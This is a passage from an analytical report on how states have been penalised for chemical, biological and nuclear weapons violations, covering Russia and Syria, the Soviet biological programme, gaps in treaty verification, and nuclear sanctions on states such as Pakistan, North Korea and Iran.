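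Chemical weapons were not the only reason for these defeats. Lithuania attributed the 2023 result to the invasion of Ukraine as well as to violations of the Convention (Lithuanian Foreign Ministry, *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*). In November 2026, Russia also failed to win a seat on the council of the UN's telecommunications agency, which has nothing to do with chemical weapons (EconoTimes, *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats*, 2026). Russia got 72 votes there, compared with 46 at the OPCW eight days later. The gap may reflect its chemical weapons record, but Russia faced different rivals for different seats, so the comparison is weak evidence.

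### Adding up the penalties

Governments have imposed many separate measures on Russia over chemical weapons. The main ones, apart from the lost elections, are these.

| Date | Imposed by | Penalty on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Britain, the United States and more than two dozen other countries | Expelled diplomats; closed the Seattle consulate |
| August 2018 and August 2019 | United States | Limits on sensitive exports, then on lending to the Russian state |
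| January 2019 | EU | Sanctions on four military intelligence officers |
| October 2020 | EU and Britain | Sanctions on six officials and a research institute |
| March 2021 | United States | Sanctions on seven officials |
| May 2024 | United States | Sanctions on three state bodies and four companies |
| October 2024 | Britain | Sanctions on Russia's chemical defence troops and their commander |
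| May 2025 | EU | Sanctions on three military bodies |
| July 2025 | Britain | Sanctions on two commanders and a supplier |
| July 2026 | Britain | Sanctions on seven people and two institutes |

UNN's *В ЕС призвали привлечь Россию к ответственности за применение химического оружия* (2026) reports that the EU is preparing new sanctions. Most sanctions over chemical weapons have hit only a handful of officials or institutes. The American limits on lending were the main exception, but they left Russia able to borrow in roubles.

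Part of the problem is that Russia was already under so many sanctions. Britain alone has sanctioned more than 3,400 people and organisations over the war in Ukraine, and the nine names it added in July 2026 lengthened that list by less than 0.3 per cent. Once governments have used most of their economic penalties on one violation, they have little left to deter the next. Syria's government had likewise been under heavy sanctions since 2011 for its repression.

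Sorting the penalties into the five kinds gives a mixed result.

| Kind | Syria | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Moderate: surrendered its declared stockpile under threat of attack, then two rounds of missile strikes | None |
| Economic | Light: sanctions on people and bodies in the chemical programme | Light: limits on exports and lending, and sanctions on officials and institutes |
| Diplomatic | Moderate: lost its OPCW voting rights | Moderate: mass expulsions in 2018 and four lost elections |
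| Legal | Light: official findings of responsibility, but no trial of its leaders | Very light: no OPCW finding that names Russia, and four suspects out of reach (three over Salisbury, one over Ukraine) |
| Reputational | Hard to separate from the rest of its conduct in the war | Hard to separate from the invasion of Ukraine |

Russia has been punished less than Syria for a larger number of recorded cases, although the agents it used on the battlefield were much less deadly than sarin. Russia still votes at the OPCW's annual conference, a right that members took away from Syria. No government has attacked Russia's chemical weapons sites, and none seems likely to while Russia has nuclear weapons.

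Neither state stopped because of the penalties it faced afterwards. Syria surrendered most of its arsenal in 2013 to avoid punishment, turned to chlorine, used sarin again in 2017 and largely stopped when it was winning the war. According to European governments, Russia poisoned Navalny after other countries had expelled its diplomats over the Salisbury poisoning. It then used gas on a scale that no state had attempted for decades.

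### Whether the response depends on the victims

Horschig and Tezcür explain weak penalties differently, arguing that governments respond more strongly when the victims are from Western countries. When Spain used mustard gas in Morocco in the 1920s, the other European powers knew and kept quiet. The League of Nations did not punish Italy's leaders for gassing Ethiopians. In the late 1960s the United States knew that Egypt was using chemical bombs in Yemen but offered only low-key criticism, partly because it was itself using herbicides in Vietnam.

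The clearest comparison is between the international responses to Darfur and Salisbury. In 2016, Amnesty International accused Sudan's government of chemical attacks on civilians in Darfur. The OPCW did not investigate, and it admitted Sudan to its Executive Council. After two Russians and a few British people fell ill in Salisbury in 2018, the OPCW promptly opened an inspection and dozens of countries acted together.

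The pattern is disturbing, but the cases differed in more than who the victims were. Horschig and Tezcür concede that some of the evidence from Darfur needed to be stronger, while Britain had samples, suspects and a modern police force. Salisbury was also an attack on the territory of a NATO member, which gave its allies their own reasons to resent it, so geography may matter as much as prejudice.

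Navalny's case fits the argument less neatly than they suggest. In February 2021, they wrote that the response to his poisoning had been limited to verbal condemnation and, in some cases, silence. But the EU and Britain had imposed sanctions over the poisoning in October 2020. The response was still much slower and smaller than after Salisbury, even though the suspected state and the type of poison were the same.

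In two other cases, the power of the violator and the deadliness of the agent seem to explain the response better than who the victims were. The people killed in Ghouta were Syrians, and their deaths led to the strongest threat of force in the record. Russia has suffered very little for gassing soldiers in Ukraine, although they are Europeans with many Western allies.

Horschig and Tezcür also note that no state has used chemical weapons against the population of a Western country in a war since the First World War, and suggest that governments feared the reaction. If so, the unequal enforcement that left people in Ethiopia and Iraq unprotected may have helped protect people in Western countries. Those countries could also retaliate militarily, so the norm can't be the whole explanation.

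### Impunity, or a norm that still restrains

There is a strong case that states can use chemical weapons with impunity. RAND concluded in 2018 that the penalties imposed on violators had not been severe enough to deter further use, and Russia's conduct since then supports that judgement. By 2025, Dutch intelligence services had found that Russian troops were routinely using chemical weapons, and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, warned that year that their use must not become normal.

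Price drew the opposite conclusion from the Syrian record in a 2017 Good Authority article, written before the Salisbury poisoning. He noted that no accused party had claimed responsibility, and that even Islamic State denied using chemical weapons. Governments disputed the facts, but none argued that the weapons should be allowed. He also saw no "stampede of would-be violators" preparing to copy Assad. In 2026 there are still few known state users, but Russia uses chemical weapons much more than it did when Price was writing.

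Chemical attacks also get a response that other atrocities don't. McCormack cites an estimate that the Syrian war had killed 470,000 people by 2015, most of them with weapons that no treaty bans outright. The Security Council did little about most of those deaths but set up a joint investigation into the chemical attacks. McCormack attributes this partly to a visceral horror of poison and partly to interests that happened to coincide. He adds that the investigations had brought nobody to justice, so the difference in response was smaller than it looked.

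Denial is weaker evidence of restraint in Ukraine than it was in Syria. In a statement to the OPCW, the UK government (2024) described a reporter from the Russian state broadcaster RT presenting footage of Russian forces dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainian troops. Chemistry World reported Britain's claim, in October 2024, that Russian forces had openly admitted using such weapons. At the OPCW, Russia still denies using them, but if it felt the stigma fully, it would presumably keep such footage off state media.

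Russia's choice of agent is better evidence for the defenders. The published findings from Ukraine concern tear gas and a choking agent. Russia appears to have kept nerve agents, which would kill far more soldiers, for covert murders it can deny. It may have done so because tear gas is cheap and easy to get, because nerve agents endanger the army that uses them, or because its leaders fear that a nerve-agent attack would bring NATO into the war. If that fear is the reason, the threat of punishment still restrains a nuclear-armed state with a veto, but only from attacks it expects other governments to treat as intolerable.

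## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the problem of detection

A chemical attack leaves victims and samples, so investigators in Syria could usually work out what had happened, even when they took years to name a culprit, but a biological weapons programme can run for decades without leaving public evidence. The Soviet Union ran the largest one known, in breach of a treaty it had helped to write, and faced almost no penalty. For much of that time nobody could prove the violation, so a weak state might have escaped punishment too, though sceptics can attribute the Soviet Union's escape to its power.

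### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, took effect in March 1975 and had 186 members by the end of 2024, according to the US State Department (2025). Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also may not have weapons or equipment designed to deliver such agents, and they must destroy any they already hold or convert them to peaceful use. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

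Whether the Convention forbids an activity therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine, and the same staff and equipment could serve a weapons programme, so an inspector who found the microbe would still have to establish what it was for. The Soviet Union also generally refused to admit foreign inspectors in those years. Western governments accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) argued that his announcement gave the false impression that the programme had never produced usable weapons.

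A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. All members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but a permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation. Nobody used this procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposal to investigate. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the Council's other ten members abstained. The United States could vote on whether the Council should investigate its own conduct, though the proposal would have failed without its vote.

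Since 1987 members have also exchanged annual reports on their biological work. The US State Department counted just over 110 reports in 2024, so about two-fifths of the members did not send one.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

According to Davis, Soviet leaders did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its biological weapons, and they considered the Convention worthless. In 1973 and 1974 they set up an organisation, later called Biopreparat, that looked like a civilian biotechnology enterprise. It had 52 sites and at its height probably employed at least 50,000 people, but civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of what any site did. The defence ministry's own biological facilities probably employed another 15,000. The United States had in fact given up its weapons, but without inspections it had no way to prove this to the Soviet Union. If Davis is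 right about what Soviet leaders believed, the lack of inspections helped to cause the violation as well as to hide it.

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people. The first reports appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). American analysts went back to their satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat and kept foreign investigators out.

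The false explanation held up well. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence, and he doubted its sources. An American academic who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Vets had also reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people, which fitted the story about meat. After Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States in 1988, Meselson called their account "completely plausible". Washington had also hurt its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators eventually found unsubstantiated.

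Some American allies also thought the evidence for the Sverdlovsk accusation was weak, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). In a 1984 report, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, the United States formally accused Moscow of keeping an offensive programme, but it could not persuade enough others for the accusation to have serious consequences for Moscow.

Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him visit. His team went to the city in 1992 and 1993 and found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19, a military site. This traced the anthrax to the compound, but the physical evidence did not settle whether anyone there had violated the Convention, because scientists disagreed about the size of the leak. Meselson thought it could have been small enough to come from defensive research, which the Convention allows, while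 American weapons specialists thought it must have been far larger.

### What governments did once they knew

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the whole Soviet biological weapons system. A few weeks later President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta and did not raise the subject. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) notes that the two leaders had other urgent business, including the future of Germany.

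Soviet documents that Hoffman published show that in January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister objected that this would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down the next day. The American and British ambassadors protested privately in May, but that summer the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still assuring his American counterpart that there were no such weapons.

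Gorbachev let American and British experts visit four institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British specialist who took part in all the visits, wrote in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the long negotiations beforehand gave the institutes time to clean up. The visitors' hosts closed some rooms on false quarantine grounds and passed off weapons test chambers as agricultural equipment.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about it. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were true, and he said so publicly in May. That September Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit any non-military biological site at any time. At three of the sites they visited in 1993 and 1994, the teams found evidence of biological activity that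 had continued after the Convention took effect.

Russia insisted on visits in return. It chose two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Russia never opened its military laboratories. The talks gradually stopped, and Kelly records that the Russian foreign minister got no reply when he wrote to the US secretary of state in April 1996.

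Russia went unpunished in these years even though the United States and Britain had detailed accounts from two senior defectors and a confession from the Russian president. In the sceptics' model, the chance of attribution had risen close to certainty, but the expected penalty had barely increased because nobody intended to act.

Power is part of the reason the programme went unpunished, though fear of retaliation probably mattered less than Russia's importance. Western governments wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on Germany and nuclear arms, and later they wanted Yeltsin to succeed. Yeltsin was also the leader who had admitted to the programme, so punishing his government might have helped the generals who were hiding it from him. The West eventually paid to help convert some of the laboratories to civilian work.

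### Iraq did not get the benefit of the doubt

Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so its earlier programme broke the norm but not, strictly speaking, the treaty. By its own account it started work by 1974, and by the end of 1990 it had biological weapons ready for use. Davis describes how Iraq hid the early work in an ostensibly civilian organisation, much as the Soviet Union had. Although Iraq was far weaker than the Soviet Union, it too escaped punishment for its biological weapons in those years. Western governments had largely stopped looking for such programmes. They had closed intelligence desks, and in 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous".

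After Iraq lost the war over Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered it, under the ceasefire terms, to give up its biological weapons. The Council also sent inspectors with sweeping rights of access and kept an oil embargo in place. Iraq still denied having had an offensive programme until July 1995, after inspectors had traced imports it could not explain. The next month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected, and Iraq then also admitted filling weapons with biological agents. Kelly saw the same pattern in the Soviet Union and Iraq, with each government denying everything until an important defector spoke and then admitting part of it. This slightly understates what the inspectors in Iraq achieved, since they had forced the first admission before the defection.

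| Period | What outsiders knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1979–89 | A suspicious outbreak, satellite images and second-hand reports | American accusations |
| Soviet Union and Russia, 1989–96 | Defectors' accounts, site visits and Yeltsin's confession | Private protests, limited visits and aid |
| Iraq, 1974–90 | Very little | Nothing |
| Iraq, 1991–95 | Strong suspicion, with little proof at first | Compulsory inspections and an embargo |
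| Iraq, 1995–2003 | A past programme, but no proof that it continued | More inspections and sanctions, then invasion |

Detection best explains the first and third rows, where a strong state and a weak one both went largely unpunished while the evidence was poor. Power matters more in the other rows. Doubt protected the Soviet Union in the 1980s but counted against Iraq after 1991. Davis reported in 1999 that the UN inspectors had no confidence that Iraq had abandoned its programme. American and British leaders used such fears to justify the 2003 invasion, but search teams then found no stockpiles, apparently because Iraq had destroyed them in 1991.

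The comparison is imperfect, because Iraq had invaded a neighbour, and the Security Council would probably not have ordered such inspections over biological weapons alone. But Iraq's defeat also left it in no position to refuse them. Kelly saw little prospect of anyone imposing even remotely similar inspections on Russia, which would probably veto a Security Council inquiry.

### Who accuses whom now

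The US State Department asserted in April 2025 that Russia had absorbed the Soviet programme, continued it and was violating the Convention. It also accused North Korea of running an offensive programme. Its findings on China and Iran were weaker, saying that both were doing research that raised concerns and that China had never shown it had dismantled a programme which, in the department's view, lasted until at least the late 1980s.

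The published evidence against Russia is mostly indirect. It includes expensive renovations at a military institute with a history of weapons work, a law against disclosing information about the Soviet programme, and annual declarations that leave out the defence ministry's sites. The renovations could be innocent, but thirty years of keeping inspectors out is harder to explain that way. The department may hold better evidence in secret, so outsiders have to take some of its conclusion on trust, even though it works for a rival of all four countries. It held no talks with Russia about the matter in 2024. The sanctions it imposed that May covered both chemical and biological weapons, and this report has already counted them as a penalty for gas attacks in Ukraine.

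Russia has kept up its own accusations against Ukraine. *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), a release from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, publicised American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. A week later a Russian general called this proof that Ukraine had broken the Convention and promised to raise it internationally, according to the Russian state news outlet Vesti. The release warned that Russia might attack or seize a laboratory holding dangerous microbes, but that risk is not evidence of a weapons programme. DisinfoWatch, which tracks disinformation, found no credible public evidence of such a programme and noted that the UN knew of none in 2022. Because the legality of biological research depends on its purpose, a government can disguise a weapons programme as public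 health work or accuse a real public health laboratory of making weapons.

In October 2026 a worker died at an anti-plague institute in Siberia, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts, according to Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The United States lodged a formal complaint and asked for more information, as ABC News' *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death* (2026) reports. The World Health Organization also pressed Moscow to be more open, though it considered the risk to the public low. The dispute was about health reporting and involved no accusation about weapons, but foreign governments still had no right under the Convention to send inspectors, nearly half a century after Sverdlovsk.

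### Two attempts to add verification

From 1995 members negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, would let them claim to be complying, and would expose the secrets of biotechnology firms and defence laboratories. Kelly thought the drug industry's anger over the Russian visits to Pfizer had contributed to the decision.

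*Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) describes the conference that followed. The United States began by publicly accusing several countries of cheating. Less than two hours before the end, it demanded that members abolish the group negotiating the protocol, and the conference adjourned for a year. The United States also wanted the conference to call on violators to end their programmes. Some countries that had not been accused resisted because they feared that acknowledging secret programmes and then doing nothing would weaken the treaty.

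The American objection had some merit. Even Kelly, who took compliance more seriously than most, doubted that any inspection procedure yet devised could determine whether Russia had given up biological weapons. But inconclusive inspections can still make a programme harder to hide, and they give an honest government a way to reassure its rivals.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. By August 2026 they had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the group's draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the part on verification concerns what later discussions might cover, so even full agreement would not yet lead to inspections. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process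 could implode. Some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better, and Richard Guthrie of CBW Events suggested the Geneva Protocol.

The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, leaving it five days to finish its work. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, and that AI and biotechnology are making biological weapons easier to develop.

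### A weapon that almost nobody claims a right to

Defenders of norms can point out that almost no government openly claims a right to biological weapons, although several openly keep nuclear ones. Soviet officials lied about the programme to the world and, as Hoffman found, to each other and to Gorbachev. The Soviet Union had reserved a right under the Geneva Protocol to retaliate with biological weapons, and Yeltsin dropped that reservation. Russia today accuses Ukraine of breaking the Convention and does not argue that it is obsolete.

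Because the Soviet Union denied having biological weapons, it could not use them to threaten or deter anyone. Defenders of norms also expect secrecy to keep a violation small, but this programme employed some 65,000 people. The stigma affected what Soviet leaders said far more than what they built. It could not do much more while outsiders were unsure what the Soviet Union was doing, because other governments had not agreed that there was a violation to condemn.

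Members of a ban without verification have to rely on luck to discover violations. They learned of the Soviet programme because maintenance workers at Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and because a scientist defected about sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded. Governments might find violations easier to detect with AI if large training projects prove harder to disguise than a vaccine laboratory.

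In the 1980s the Reagan administration was more alarmed about Soviet biological weapons than almost anyone else, but Wampler and Blanton conclude that even its accusations understated the programme. The State Department now accuses only two of the Convention's 186 members of running offensive programmes. That would be a good record for any arms treaty, but the count could also be too low.

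## Whether the threat of penalties kept states from building nuclear weapons

A country that wants nuclear weapons needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that produce them are much harder to disguise than a vaccine laboratory. Outsiders therefore know fairly well which countries have tried to build a bomb. That makes nuclear weapons the best available test of whether penalties restrain states that never break the rule. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but as of 2026 nine have it.

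### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It treats its members unequally. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, have no deadline for giving up their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check that their nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, they may develop nuclear power with other members' help, and the five nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

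About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member can leave with three months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. It can also get close to building a bomb without leaving, because the treaty lets members enrich uranium for reactors, and the same machines can enrich it further for weapons.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither did South Sudan, which has no nuclear programme. When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, it defied a norm that many governments shared, but it didn't violate the treaty. North Korea and Iran did join, so they had treaty obligations to break.

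### How sanctions can fail every time and still work

Suppose twenty states would each gain 100 from having a bomb. Sixteen of them trade heavily with the United States and rely on it for protection, so each would lose 150 under American sanctions. The other four are isolated and would lose only 30. If every state sees an 80 per cent chance of sanctions, the sixteen expect to lose 120 and don't build a bomb, while the four expect to lose 24 and build one.

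| | No threat of sanctions | Credible threat |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent states that start a programme | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Isolated states that start a programme | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Sanctioned states that give up | No state sanctioned | 0 of 4 |

The threat of sanctions prevented 80 per cent of the programmes, but a researcher who studied only the sanctioned states would see sanctions fail in all four cases and might conclude that they are useless.

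The researcher would also see four failures if the other sixteen states had never wanted a bomb. To rule that out, the researcher must check whether dependent states started programmes before the threat existed, and whether they stopped starting new ones afterwards while isolated states continued to.

This problem affects research on all kinds of sanctions. Nooruddin (2002) used a statistical model that jointly estimates whether a government imposes sanctions and whether they succeed. The study found that the unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to work, so a simple count of successes misrepresents how effective sanctions can be.

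### Miller's study of American sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for this selection effect in the history of nuclear weapons. He combined a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and detailed histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. He places the turning point in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible and the United States began to impose them regularly.

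Miller measures a state's vulnerability to sanctions by how much it depends on the United States for its economy and security. As his theory predicts, he found that highly dependent states became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes once the threat of sanctions was credible. Sanctions imposed since the late 1970s did not halt programmes already under way, but the threat of them deterred other states from starting. Sanctions look ineffective because the states that still tried were inward-looking regimes with little to lose.

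According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since. The rate fell from about one new programme every two years to one every fifteen years or more. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, adds that the countries seeking weapons more recently were all "rogue" states outside the American sphere of influence.

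This is much better evidence than a list of failed sanctions because it includes states that didn't start weapons programmes. It also partly answers the objection that dependent states never wanted the bomb. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes Miller's finding that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia began moving towards nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964. Miller thinks American efforts helped to stop all of them except India. But those efforts began before the sanctions laws, so not all of the successes can be attributed to the laws.

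### South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan

South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. It planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship, including the alliance against North Korea, and South Korea cancelled it in January 1976. Congress did not pass the first of the sanctions laws until some months later, so a patron could evidently make a convincing threat without one.

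Taiwan, which had also relied on American protection, took longer to persuade. In 1976 it promised Washington that it would not extract plutonium, but it secretly resumed work in the 1980s, so the first threat had only partly worked. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States with evidence, and American officials then made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium. This second threat worked because the United States had an informant inside the programme.

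The United States did not have to carry out its main threat in either country, so a study of imposed sanctions could easily miss both cases. Both fit Miller's argument about dependence, but they are less direct evidence that threats deter states from starting a weapons program, since both governments had already begun one. States that dropped the idea sooner left fewer documents.

Pakistan is harder to reconcile with the view that dependence on the United States is enough to keep a state from building nuclear weapons. It began its programme in 1972, after losing a war with India in which its eastern half became independent as Bangladesh. The United States cut off aid in April 1979. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. It resumed aid on a large scale in the early 1980s while Pakistan continued its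 nuclear work. The United States cut off aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. By then Pakistan could probably build a bomb.

Each of the sixteen dependent states in the example would lose 150 from sanctions. If a state's patron suddenly needs its help in a war, and the chance of sanctions falls from 80 to 30 per cent, the state's expected loss drops from 120 to 45 and building the bomb becomes worthwhile. Pakistan's case shows how quickly the threat weakens when the enforcer wants something else more. It doesn't contradict Miller's finding about new programmes, because Pakistan had started its programme before the sanctions laws existed.

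### Who paid, and for what

Other governments have treated India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran very differently.

| State | Relation to the treaty | Nuclear status | Main penalties | What limited them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Tested in 1974 and 1998 | Restricted nuclear trade; American sanctions after 1998 | Its value as a partner |
| Israel | Never joined | Widely believed to have weapons; never confirmed it | Almost none | American protection |
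| Pakistan | Never joined | Tested in 1998 | Aid cuts in 1979 and 1990; sanctions after 1998 | Two wars in Afghanistan |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, broke its inspection duties, announced withdrawal in 2003 | First test in 2006 | Heavy UN sanctions | Chinese support; danger of war |
| Iran | Member, found in breach of its inspection agreement | No known bomb | Heavy sanctions; attacks in 2025 and 2026 | Russian and Chinese support, which didn't prevent the attacks |

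The NPT explains some of this difference, because India, Israel and Pakistan had made no promise under it and other governments had weaker legal grounds for punishing them. But their legal position doesn't explain why Israel fared so much better than Pakistan, or why India's position improved after it tested. In 2008 the countries that control most nuclear exports exempted India from their usual restrictions at the request of the United States, which wanted a closer partnership with India. Pakistan received no exemption, though the United States had lifted most of its remaining sanctions on both countries after the attacks of September 2001.

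Power mattered in these cases mainly because it made states useful to the United States. This supports the sceptics' claim that protected states face only light penalties, although India had limited access to foreign nuclear technology for more than thirty years.

### Did the treaty delay North Korea?

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying power reactors. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. Defenders of treaties cite those 21 years as evidence that the NPT slowed North Korea down, but Pakistan, which never joined, took 26 years from starting its programme to testing a bomb. A test can also take this long because bombs are difficult to make, or because a government has reasons not to test one it could build.

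The treaty did little at first to restrain North Korea, which began running a reactor suited to making plutonium in 1986 and didn't accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. The dispute led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea stopped its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors.

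The think tank CNAS (2019) credits this deal with freezing North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. North Korea secretly started enriching uranium during that time, although CNAS notes that the United States had already failed to meet its own commitments. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested a bomb within four years.

The treaty therefore deserves some credit for a delay of up to eight years, but not for all 21. Without it, inspectors would have had no right to take the samples that exposed North Korea, and other governments would have had no breach to negotiate over. But North Korea agreed to the freeze because of an American offer and the danger of war. Its promise as a treaty member had restrained it very little on its own.

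North Korea announced in January 2003 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It claimed that it had already served almost all of its notice period when it tried to withdraw in 1993. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether it left lawfully. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. The sanctions later became very heavy, but by then North Korea already had nuclear weapons, and no state has attacked it.

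### The strikes on Iran

Iran has suffered more than any of the other four, and it is the only one without a known bomb. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has always called its work peaceful. In 2015 it accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, but the United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to near weapons grade.

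In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for the first time. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that this war also damaged nuclear facilities.

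Bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but outsiders now know much less about what it has. Associated Press reports that the IAEA hasn't been able to check Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent since June 2025. The agency's head has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning, and they still don't know exactly where the plant is.

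Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. Its politicians are also considering leaving the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate over nuclear policy, and RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, reported on 23 November that parliament had drafted several withdrawal bills and was awaiting a decision from the authorities. Leaving with proper notice would be lawful but would not excuse earlier breaches.

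Other governments could draw opposite lessons from this. A government considering a weapons programme may fear being bombed long before it finishes, which should discourage it from starting. But a government that has already started can compare Iran with North Korea and decide that stopping halfway is more dangerous than finishing. CNAS also argued in 2019 that the United States struggled to offer convincing relief to countries that gave up their weapons programmes. A state that expects punishment either way has little reason to comply with a threat. Iraq had given up its weapons and still suffered sanctions and an invasion.

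The dispute over Iran also kept the treaty's 2026 review conference, which ended on 22 May, from agreeing on a document. The draft included a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats said that the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran, while Iran objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference was the third in a row to fail, which its president called "disastrous for this regime".

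In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blamed the deadlock on a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. The conference president mentioned difficulties in more than one section of the text, so removing the sentence on Iran might not have been enough. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) still found divisions in November over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. But a failed conference doesn't weaken anyone's legal duties, and members restated their general support for the treaty.

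### Other reasons countries held back

Miller's measure of dependence doesn't separate two reasons a country might not build a bomb. A country that relies on the United States for its security has a lot to lose from American sanctions, but it also has less need for a bomb because a nuclear power protects it. Japan could be avoiding punishment, or it could be satisfied with its alliance. The two explanations overlap, since a threat to withdraw protection frightens only a country that values it. Miller also expects dependent states to be more sensitive to norms that the United States promotes, so even in his theory material penalties don't explain everything.

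Reviewers of his later book raised other objections in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable (2019). One argued that he neglected the Soviet Union, which had "colluded" with the United States to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Two others, Sarkar and MacDonald, thought he paid too little attention to the countries that sold nuclear technology. Those countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s to restrict such sales, at almost the same time as Congress was passing its sanctions laws. It is therefore hard to tell from comparing the years before and after whether states held back because they feared sanctions or because they had trouble buying equipment.

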